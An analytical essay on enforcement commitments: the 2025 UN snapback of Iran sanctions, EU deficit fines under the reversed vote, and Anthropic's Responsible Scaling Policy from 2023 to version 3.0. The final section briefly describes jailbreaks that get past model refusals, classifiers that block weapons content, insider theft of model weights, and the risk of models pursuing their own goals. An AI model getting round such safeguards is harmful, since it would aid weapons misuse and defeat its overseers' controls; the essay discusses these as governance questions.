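Russia's ambassador told the Council on 26 September 2025 that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". China and Iran take the same view. Russia's chargé d'affaires had set out the country's case in a legal note to the UN before the Europeans acted.

Polyanskiy (2025) argued first, in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, that the Europeans had skipped the dispute procedure. Paragraph 36 of the deal puts notification to the Security Council at the end of a series of steps, and the Europeans had completed none of the later ones. According to Russia, the procedure had never begun, because the Joint Commission had not decided to activate it and the parties had never agreed on how to count the days. Britain answered that resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant.

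The wording of paragraph 36 gives Russia's argument about the sequence some support, since it suggests that a state should finish the earlier steps first. But the resolution only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedures, while the paragraphs on notification begin with the binding "decides". Russia's reading would also defeat the clause's purpose, because the drafters reversed the vote in the Council to prevent a single state from blocking snapback. If the commission had to agree by consensus before a complaint could go forward, Iran, Russia or China could each use its seat there to block it.

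Russia next argues that the Europeans had lost the right to complain because they had broken the deal themselves. They had gone along with American sanctions and, in October 2023, kept European sanctions that the deal required them to lift. The note cites a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice for the principle that a party can't claim rights under an agreement it is violating. France told the Council in March 2026 that it had never violated its obligations. The October 2023 decision makes this a little hard to accept in full, although the Europeans had justified the decision as a response to Iran's own breaches.

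The resolution gives the right to complain to a "participant State" and does not require that state to have kept all its own commitments. The Europeans had never left the deal, whereas the United States had left it before trying to trigger snapback in 2020. If every breach cancelled the right to complain, each side could use the other's breaches to block its complaints, and nobody could use the clause after a few years of disputes.

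Polyanskiy also argued that Iran's breaches were lawful, because Iran had complied for a year after the American withdrawal and paragraph 36 allows a party to stop performing when others fail to. This is Russia's best argument about who wrecked the deal, and many people who dislike Iran's government would accept much of it. It is weaker as an argument about the snapback, because the standard in paragraph 11 is what the complaining state believes.

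Iran relies most on the expiry date. In a letter of 2 December 2026, its envoy Gholamhossein Darzi objected to a new report by the UN Secretary-General on resolution 2231, arguing that the resolution and everything under it had ended on 18 October 2025, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. But this argument works only if the earlier ones show that the Europeans' notification had no effect. If the September snapback was valid, paragraph 9 prevented the expiry, and paragraph 12 cancelled the paragraph that contained the expiry date.

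The Europeans have the better case on the wording, though the unfinished dispute procedure is the weakest part of that case. No court has authority to issue a binding ruling on the question. The International Court of Justice could give a non-binding advisory opinion if the Security Council or the General Assembly asked for one.

Most Council members treat the sanctions as in force. In March 2026 Russia and China objected to a meeting on the sanctions, and the Council overruled them by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Members voted the same way on 27 October. No member can veto a procedural decision like this, so the majority can always hold a meeting.

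### Sanctions without a committee

The restored resolutions require Iran to stop enriching uranium and to stop work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They ban arms sales to and by Iran, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. A sanctions committee should supervise these measures, with a panel of experts to investigate violations. Sievers and Daws noted in 2020 that resolution 2231 did not explicitly name the bodies that would manage the sanctions if they returned. They presumed that the old committee would come back, and thought a panel probably would too.

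The committee returned only on paper, because it works by consensus and Russia and China do not recognise it. According to The National, it still had no chair by September 2026 and could do nothing. Pakistan's representative had complained in March that the dispute was also keeping members from appointing chairs for the Council's other committees.

In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight experts for the panel, and China and Russia rejected all of them. The panel's mandate then came up for renewal. The drafters in 2015 had protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the panel that would report on compliance. The Council had created the original panel in 2010 for an initial period of one year, so the panel needed a new vote to continue. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend the mandate for another year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, ending the mandate before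 the panel had started work. Russia had ended the North Korea panel's mandate with a veto in 2024.

AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentioned a possible replacement for the experts outside the UN, modelled on the one for North Korea, with France, Germany, Britain and the United States as members. Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that, two weeks after the veto, the United States was pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body.

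Without the panel, the evidence on arms transfers comes mostly from governments with a stake in the dispute. Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions and of receiving Iranian-designed Shahed drones for its war in Ukraine. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have "shined the light" on banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. Drone deliveries began years before the snapback, and the majority considers any made since the embargo was restored illegal. The panel would have examined questions such as whether the embargo reduced these deliveries.

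Davenport predicted in 2025 that the snapback would have little economic effect, because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the trade and investment that the deal allowed. The UN measures also do not ban purchases of Iran's main export, oil. The European Union restored its own, wider sanctions within two days, including a ban on Iranian oil, but European companies had bought almost none since 2018.

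Later events make the snapback's effect even harder to isolate. War broke out again in early 2026, and AP reported in September that it had reached a stalemate after more than six months. The Trump administration was also trying to cut Iran off from its remaining trading partners, and on the day of the veto it imposed sanctions on digital currency networks that it accused of serving Iran. A fall in Iran's trade during these months could have come from the fighting, the American measures or the UN sanctions. The UN sanctions are the least likely cause, since governments that still wanted to trade with Iran could side with Russia and China and treat the sanctions as expired.

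It briefly seemed that the sanctions might be useful in bargaining. After the United States and Iran announced a memorandum of understanding in June 2026, the leaders of France, Britain, Germany and Italy said they were ready to lift relevant sanctions if Iran took clear and verifiable steps on its nuclear programme, according to IANS's *France, UK, Germany, Italy welcome US-Iran deal; signal readiness to lift sanctions* (2026). By November the G7 governments were again calling on Iran to cooperate with inspectors and promising to keep implementing the restored sanctions, according to *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

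### What the threat achieved

Iran kept to the deal's main limits for more than three years after sanctions relief began, including a year after the United States left. During that time the threat met the condition for deterrence, p × C > G, fairly comfortably. Any of several governments could restore the sanctions, so p was high. C was also large, because Iran was selling oil again and hoped for foreign investment. But it is hard to give the snapback much of the credit, because Iran was also receiving the benefits it had bargained for, which gave it a reason to comply even without a threat.

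The American withdrawal changed C more than p. The snapback's threat was to take back the relief Iran had gained in 2015. From 2018 American sanctions took most of that relief away while Iran was still complying, so the Europeans had much less left to threaten. They could still threaten Iran with the loss of legal arms purchases after 2020, renewed UN bans on enrichment and missiles, and the stigma of Chapter VII sanctions. Iran waited a year to see whether the Europeans could make up for the lost trade. When they could not, it began to exceed the deal's limits.

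The clause provided no remedy for a breach by the United States, which may have been its most serious flaw. The negotiators had designed it assuming Iran would be the one to break the deal. When the United States left first, Iran could respond only by reducing its own compliance, which then became the ground for sanctions against it.

From 2019 to 2025, the threat of snapback failed to keep Iran within the 2015 deal's limits, but it may have kept Iran from going further. Iran stopped at 60% enrichment, short of weapons grade, and did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fear of sanctions could have contributed, but so could fear of an Israeli or American attack, which would have been far more damaging. The June 2025 strikes showed that the fear of attack was realistic.

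The Europeans held back partly because they feared how Iran would respond. Iran first warned that it would stop complying with the deal, and as it stopped complying anyway, it threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead. For years the Europeans also hoped to revive the deal, and using the snapback would have ended that hope. Resolution 2231 kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but even a self-executing response depends on somebody being willing to start it.

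The clearest sign that the threat of snapback gave leverage came in the 30 days after the notification. Iran signed the Cairo agreement with the IAEA twelve days after the notification, and its ministers negotiated until almost the end of the period. But the concession was small, and Iran abandoned the agreement that autumn, after the sanctions returned.

The sanctions have not brought the inspectors back. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Council on 27 October 2026 that his inspectors had been ready to return for many months, and that Iran had still not let them verify the 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that the only exception was the Bushehr power plant. Russia, China and Iran say inspections can resume fully only once hostilities end and Iran has convincing guarantees against further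 attacks, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*.

Lifting the sanctions would be harder than restoring them was. Polyanskiy warned that resolution 2231 contains no way to end them a second time. He was wrong to call an indefinite penalty unprecedented, since the sanctions on North Korea have no end date either. The Council could still end the sanctions on Iran by passing a new resolution, but Britain, France or the United States could each veto it. Russia and China would first have to decide whether to vote on ending sanctions that, in their view, ended in 2025.

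## European Union deficit fines and the reversed vote

Iran had no seat on the Security Council, so the governments that voted on its sanctions did not expect to face them. The European Union has used a similar reversed vote for fines on its own members. Ministers who judge another government's budget there know that their own may be judged later.

Countries that share a currency worry about one another's borrowing, because they may have to rescue a member that can't repay its debts. The EU's treaty therefore requires governments to avoid excessive deficits, and a protocol sets the limit at 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. In 1997, shortly before launching the euro, the governments added the Stability and Growth Pact, which consisted of a resolution and two regulations meant to make enforcement quick and strict.

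### From finding to fine

The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) sets out the original procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitored budgets and made recommendations. The Council of the EU, which seats one minister from each government, usually the finance minister for budget matters, made the decisions. The ministers first had to find that a country's deficit was excessive and set a deadline for correcting it. If the country's government did too little, they could find that it had taken no effective action, then give it formal notice to reduce the deficit, and finally impose a fine or demand an interest-free deposit.

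After the first finding, each step needed two-thirds of the votes, weighted roughly by country size, and the accused government could not vote. If the ministers failed to agree at any step, the procedure stopped. The Pact allowed ten months from the reporting of the budget figures to sanctions, and its resolution "invited" the ministers always to impose them on a euro country that failed to act. But the treaty said only that they "may" do so, so the fine still depended on the ministers' decision.

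### France and Germany in 2003

The ministers found excessive deficits in Germany in January 2003 and in France that June. By November the Commission had concluded that neither government was doing enough. It recommended giving both formal notice to cut their underlying deficits in 2004, France by 1% of GDP and Germany by 0.8%. On 25 November the ministers voted on the recommendations, and none received the required majority.

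Only euro countries could vote on giving notice. In the French case the other eleven had 60 votes, and giving notice needed 40. Germany and Italy had ten votes each and could block it with the help of any third country, even Luxembourg, which had two. Neither France nor Germany could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. In 2004 the Commission also recommended an early warning about Italy's budget, and the ministers did not adopt that either.

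After rejecting the Commission's text, the ministers agreed on their own, which held both procedures "in abeyance" as long as France and Germany kept their public promises to bring their deficits below 3% by 2005. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the agreement because the ministers had departed from the treaty's procedure and changed their earlier recommendations without a new recommendation from the Commission.

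However, the Court would not annul the failed votes. It reasoned that the ministers had taken no decision it could annul, since no rule of EU law turned their failure to decide into a decision after a set period. It accepted that a procedure could stall because the ministers could not reach a majority, and it left open whether they could ever have a duty to act. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research institute, told VOA that the Council had the final say on fines.

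The day after the ruling in its favour, the Commission put off any new recommendations on France and Germany until the autumn, as King reported in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (2004). In December it decided that neither case needed further steps for the time being, and neither country paid a fine. The next year the governments amended the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), which set the deadlines, to give themselves and offenders more time.

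### The 2011 reform

After the Greek debt crisis, EU lawmakers wrote the kind of rule that the Court had looked for and not found. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), once the ministers find that a euro country has taken no effective action, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within 10 days. The preamble states the purpose, which was that the ministers' role in sanctions "should be limited".

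The treaty sets the qualified majority for this vote at 72% of the ministers voting, who must also represent 65% of the population of their countries. Nineteen countries used the euro in 2016, so 18 ministers could vote on a fine for Spain. The table compares the new rule with an ordinary vote to impose the fine, which would need 55% of the ministers and the same share of the population. (Until March 2017 a government could ask for an older system of weighted votes, which would have given slightly different numbers.)

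| | Ordinary vote to impose a fine | Reversed vote to reject a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers needed | 10 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Result if nine want the fine and nine oppose it | No fine | Fine |
| Result if six want the fine and twelve oppose it | No fine | Fine |

Three countries could stop the others from rejecting a fine if their combined population was large enough. Germany, the Netherlands and Austria had about 37% of the relevant population, so the other fifteen countries could not have reached the 65% needed for rejection without one of them. An alliance like the one in 2003 would have been far too small to protect France or Germany from a fine.

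The regulation did not apply the reversed vote to the earlier finding that a government had failed to act. In a separate 2012 treaty, the euro governments promised to support the Commission on deficit findings unless a qualified majority of them disagreed. With both changes, the ministers gave up most of their power to protect one another.

### Spain and Portugal in 2016

The first real test came in July 2016. In June 2013 the ministers had told Spain and Portugal to correct their deficits, and both had missed their deadlines before. Spain had missed every target up to then, according to Public Finance Focus' *EU agrees to waive fiscal fines for Spain and Portugal*. On 12 July the ministers found that neither country had taken effective action. According to the record of the meeting, the Council of the EU's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2016), the decisions "will trigger sanctions".

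The European Commission acknowledged in *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) that this finding legally obliged it to propose a fine. But the 2011 regulation also let it recommend reducing or cancelling the fine because of "exceptional economic circumstances" or after a "reasoned request" from the country concerned. The law defined exceptional circumstances quite narrowly, as a severe downturn or an unusual event outside the government's control, but the regulation set no standard for what counted as a good reason in a request.

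Spain sent its request the day after the finding, and Portugal followed on 18 July. On 27 July the Commission recommended that both fines be zero.

*Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (Council of the EU, 2017) cancels the €2.16 billion fine Spain faced, although several paragraphs of its reasoning support the fine. Spain's economy had grown by 3.2% in 2015, and no exceptional event excused the deficit. Spain had objected that the method for measuring its budget effort was unfair when inflation was unexpectedly low. A second method, which would probably favour Spain in those conditions, still found no cumulative effort from 2013 to 2015, although ministers had asked for 3% of GDP. The decision cancels the fine because of Spain's earlier reforms, its difficult economy (unemployment had peaked at 26.1%) and new promises from a caretaker government.

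Portugal faced a fine of about €359 million, or 0.2% of GDP. It argued that a fine would make the deficit harder to correct, and that sanctions were inappropriate just after Britain had voted to leave the EU. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) rejects the first argument, on the grounds that the fine was small enough to be compatible with correcting the deficit, and only notes the uncertainty after the British vote. It cancels the fine because of Portugal's past budget cuts and its commitments for 2016 and 2017.

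The ministers accepted both recommendations, and the formal decisions followed on 9 August, four weeks after the findings. Bion reports in *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* that Peter Kazimír, the Slovak finance minister who then chaired the ministers' meetings, wrote that there was no appetite for overturning the Commission's proposals.

Overturning the Commission's recommendations would have been hard anyway. The ministers could change a recommendation only by qualified majority, so 13 of the 18 would have had to vote for a fine on Spain. Under the ordinary rule, ten could have been enough. Germany, the Netherlands and Austria could have stopped the other ministers from rejecting a fine that the Commission had proposed, but they could not have imposed one on their own. The reform had made a fine nearly certain if the Commission wanted it, but harder to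 impose than before if the Commission did not.

### Where the discretion went

The governments had reversed the vote to stop ministers from sparing one another, and the choice of whether to spare a country passed to the Commission. A 2020 staff review, summarised in the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), noted that the reversed vote had increased the Commission's role, but that the Commission "had refrained from proposing financial sanctions".

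The Commission is a better judge than the ministers in one respect, because it has no budget deficit of its own to hide. But national governments nominate its members, and it needs their cooperation on everything else it does. It may also have been right to recommend against fining Spain. A fine adds to the deficit it is meant to punish, and by July 2016 nobody could undo the budgets of 2013 to 2015. Schelling described this problem of a threat that its maker has no incentive to carry out, and the reversed vote did not give the Commission that incentive.

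Officials can also use discretion earlier, when they decide whether the conditions for a penalty have been met. The ministers had extended France's deadline several times on the Commission's recommendation, most recently in 2015, so the question of a fine never arose. Asked in May 2016 why the Commission gave France leeway, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it did so "because it is France". American presidents had likewise protected Pakistan's aid through their yearly certifications. In the Spanish and Portuguese cases, the penalty could be set at zero, so the ministers could state that both countries had failed without committing anyone to a fine. This probably helped them to make an honest finding.

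### Fines for false figures

The EU did fine Spain, a year before it cancelled the larger penalty. In March 2012 Spain sent the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, deficit figures for previous years. Seven weeks later it reported that some of its regions had spent €4.5 billion more than the figures showed, including €1.9 billion in Valencia. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 December 2017* (2017), Eurostat then visited Spain four times, and the Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2014. The Commission's report of May 2015 found serious negligence. Valencia's court of auditors had pointed out every year that the region was approving accounts that left out some health spending.

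On 13 July 2015 the ministers fined Spain €18.93 million, the first fine for manipulated data under the 2011 regulation, according to the Council of the EU (2015). Spain challenged the fine in court and lost. In 2018 the ministers fined Austria €26.8 million for misreported debt in the province of Salzburg.

The reversed vote did not apply to these fines. The regulation provides only that the ministers "may decide" to impose them, and the same 72% majority has to vote in favour. Ministers imposed fines under this rule but none under the reversed vote, even though the reversed vote made punishment easier.

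The nature of the offence explains much of this. A deficit depends on growth, inflation and unemployment as well as on a government's choices, so a government can always blame something else. False accounts can be proved from records, and a recession does not excuse them. Spain had also corrected its figures itself, much as India announced its own nuclear tests, although the Commission still had to establish negligence. Ministers who might one day need sympathy over a deficit have less reason to expect to need it over false accounts. They also rely on one another's figures, as they had learned in 2009, when a new Greek government revealed a deficit more than three times the earlier forecast.

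The fine was also small. The formula started from 5% of the misreported amount, or €94.65 million, but ministers cut this by four-fifths because a single regional authority was responsible and the national statisticians had cooperated. Courthouse News reported that they also thought the error had "no significant impact" on the EU's economic oversight. Spain paid about 1% of the sum that Valencia had left out, and the cancelled deficit fine would have been 114 times as large. The process took more than three years from Spain's admission, so these fines are better evidence that ministers will punish a clear and minor offence than that the threat of a fine deters one.

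### Effects on budgets and the 2024 reform

The limit may have influenced budgets even though nobody paid a fine for exceeding it. The Commission's text for the 2024 reform, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes the 3% procedure as "effective in influencing fiscal policy", though the Commission runs that procedure. Independent research partly supports this claim. Caselli and Wingender (2021), in the *European Economic Review*, compared actual deficits with an estimate of what they would have been without the 3% limit. They found fewer large deficits but also fewer surpluses, with more countries close to the limit, which suggests that governments treated 3% as a target as well as a ceiling.

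Studies of this kind have a selection problem similar to the one in research on sanctions, because governments that already want to borrow less are more willing to accept strict rules. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018) reviewed 30 studies of fiscal rules in general and found that rules appeared to restrain budgets, but the evidence was weaker in studies that accounted for this problem.

If the limit worked, the fine can't have contributed much, because its probability was close to zero. Governments had other reasons to avoid a public finding, including embarrassment, higher borrowing costs and the possible loss of EU funds. The 2016 findings exposed Spain and Portugal to a suspension of regional funding, but in November the Commission concluded that it no longer had to propose one. Portugal got its deficit below 3% in 2016 and Spain in 2018, both within their new deadlines. Both economies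 were growing, which would have reduced the deficits in any case.

The 2024 reform made fines smaller in the hope of making them more likely, which in the earlier formula means lowering C to raise p. Fines can now be up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until the government takes effective action, according to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*. For Spain in 2016, that would have been at most about €540 million every six months, so the total would have taken two years to reach the old fine. A penalty that grows while the offence continues also gives the government a reason to change course, unlike a single fine for past budgets.

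The reform also simplified the finding, because ministers now judge a government mainly by its net spending, which it controls more directly than its deficit. Arguments about method like Spain's should therefore carry less weight. The flat fine of 0.2% remained in the 2011 regulation. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed bringing it into line with the smaller, gradual fines, but proposed no change to the fines for false statistics. Under the reformed procedure, the Commission must still recommend a fine before ministers can impose one.

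## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023–2026

Unlike European finance ministers, who judge one another's budgets, an AI company with an if-then commitment judges itself. It tests its own model, decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and may then have to hold back a product it wants to sell. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published one of the first policies of this kind in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

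### The expert adviser

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky explained the idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could coach a beginner through the work would give that knowledge to anyone who could use it. He imagined a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment would apply once the model gave this person a substantial chance (he suggested more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

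The developer would then need two safeguards. First, it would have to offer the model only in ways that reliably kept a determined user from getting the advice. Training the model to refuse would not be enough, because users can get around refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Second, it would have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. A developer that could not provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it, and would probably have to pause development when tests showed that the model was close to being able to give the advice.

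The ideal test would give beginners a laboratory and the model, and compare them with a control group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that test with real weapons. Researchers can use a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of the model to learn which steps are hardest, but they mostly ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly is far from the threshold, but one that does well may not be near it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. If a model passed them, the developer should assume that it might well have the dangerous capability. He also noted that the companies' own thresholds used phrases, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", that left a lot of room for interpretation.

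Karnofsky had several reasons for committing before such a model existed. Strong security takes years to build, so a company that expects to cross the threshold in two years has to start hiring now. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does, since a commitment requires little of sceptics beyond paying for the tests. Companies might also compete on safeguards if they could not sell powerful models without them, and regulators could later copy what worked.

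The same primer lists the approach's weaknesses. The science was very young, and testers could probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely. It suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. A careful company might hold back while a careless one went ahead, so Karnofsky suggested "escape clauses" that would release a developer if a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. He did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and thought regulation would eventually have to replace them.

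### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level required stricter safeguards than the last. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. If Anthropic lacked the required safeguards, it had to pause deployment and development until they were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, described the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

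Anthropic's own staff ran the tests, and under the first version of the policy the board approved them in advance. From 2024, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final finding and reported it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Changes to the policy required the board's approval after consultation with the Trust, which had no veto.

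The Anthropic board that had adopted the pledge could also cancel it, because Anthropic had not bound itself to a third party, as Schelling's house buyer did by making a bet.

The early revisions mostly loosened requirements that had proved awkward. By October 2024 Anthropic had found a few lapses, none of which it considered dangerous. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform its best. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made them worse. It also replaced its fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

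These changes may well have improved the testing, but they also made the trigger depend more on judgment, like a US president's certification about Pakistan, and less on a fact anyone could check, like Japan's missed deadline of 1937.

### ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. In one of its trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it treated the doubt as sufficient reason to act. Karnofsky had hoped developers would use a safety margin in this way.

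The main change for users was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen questions and answers and block weapons-related content. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and let some trusted customers work without the classifiers. To protect the model weights, it used more than a hundred controls, including requiring a second person's approval for access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

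Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for these controls. The previous text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new text excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and all sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was involved. In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. Only a small number of employees could steal the weights.

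That is a reasonable argument about which danger is larger, but a terrorist group could get the weights through an employee who sells them, and Karnofsky's example asked for protection against theft as well as jailbreaks. Anthropic changed the requirement just before it had to declare that it complied. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic thought the old wording was a mistake or had failed to meet it, because the same people wrote the standard and decided whether the company met it.

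Since Anthropic judged the safeguards ready in time for the release, it did not have to decide whether to honour the pledge to stop.

### Version 3.0

The policy also covered models that could automate AI research, because these might speed up progress and bring every other danger sooner. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic found that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the first of its research thresholds. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was managing the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own, and it published a report on that risk anyway.

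Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research have security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers.

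The old pledge applied to Anthropic's own models regardless of what other companies did. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, and only for models it calls "highly capable", which it defines by their ability to accelerate AI research. A model that was dangerous only because it could help people make weapons would not trigger either promise.

| Situation when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | Promise |
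|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic at least matches their safeguards |
| A competitor has one, or soon will, and its safeguards are weak | No promise to delay |
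| Anthropic can't tell which situation it is in | It uses its best judgment |

Karnofsky's escape clause was meant for the case in the third row. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post he wrote after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky writes that earlier versions also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Version 3.0 therefore changed the default more than it changed the possible outcomes. Anthropic previously had to stop unless its board publicly rewrote the rule, whereas it may now continue unless it finds strong evidence about its competitors. Such evidence is hard to get when every company keeps its best models secret.

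### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued mainly that if it paused while competitors went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It said this had not happened yet, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument's strength depends on how other companies would respond to a pause. Suppose four companies are building equally capable models and each adds two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from eight points to six. A pause makes things worse only if the other three together add more than two further points, either because they take over the missing company's customers and researchers or because nobody is left to show them how to do better. This could happen, but Anthropic has an obvious interest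 in believing it would, and it gave no estimate.

A second reason was that the evidence was unclear. When Anthropic wrote the first policy, it expected tests to show fairly plainly whether a model was dangerous. By 2026 its models passed the easy tests, and nobody had agreed on harder ones. Anthropic (2026) also cited the political climate. It had hoped that company policies would lead to laws binding everyone, but governments had done much less than it expected. Some of the security it had promised for later models was very hard for one company to achieve alone.

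GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, describes another justification, which is that a company can be more honest about how dangerous its models are if it no longer has to stop. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. American presidents had the same reason to keep certifying that Pakistan had no bomb.

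The new version adds several reporting duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and say whether it has met them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on risk. But if they rely heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. A revision in April 2026 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

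### The critics

Many critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new rules. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that in almost every conversation he had had about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. They had contrasted it with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he found clear and consistent. Another commenter disputed the exception, citing Karnofsky's own papers on if-then commitments.

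Karnofsky anticipated this objection in his post, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although he granted that people could easily have got the impression that it was binding itself. He is right about the text, and his 2024 primer had also warned against relying on voluntary commitments. But a company can benefit from an impression that its documents don't support. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how far Anthropic gained from people who had acted on its promises. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave part of the answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that the company had recruited thousands of candidates and that many had joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He did not say how many had the pledge to pause in mind.

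Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, said he had never given the policy any credence and so did not feel betrayed. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said in advance that the policy was empty.

Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, later included the lost pledge in a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought contradicted its talk of safety. He also complained that a separate document, which Anthropic had written to comply with new laws, contained nothing binding about models the company used only internally. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including delaying a model and filtering biology questions very aggressively. These decisions are good evidence that the company will sometimes accept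 losses for safety, but they don't answer the complaint that it had given up a rule that would have required it to do so.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the policy saying that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic, like any company, was already free to do this. Competitors, governments and the public cannot rely on a pause that is optional.

### The weapons thresholds

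The two weapons thresholds in the current policy are CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known types of weapon, and is close to Karnofsky's example. Anthropic responds to it by maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. Since these are already in place, it makes little difference whether Anthropic concludes in a new model's system card, the document that reports its test results, that the model has crossed CB-1.

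The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. In February 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under Anthropic's 26 May rewording, a model must be able to replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. However, the weapons now need only be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19.

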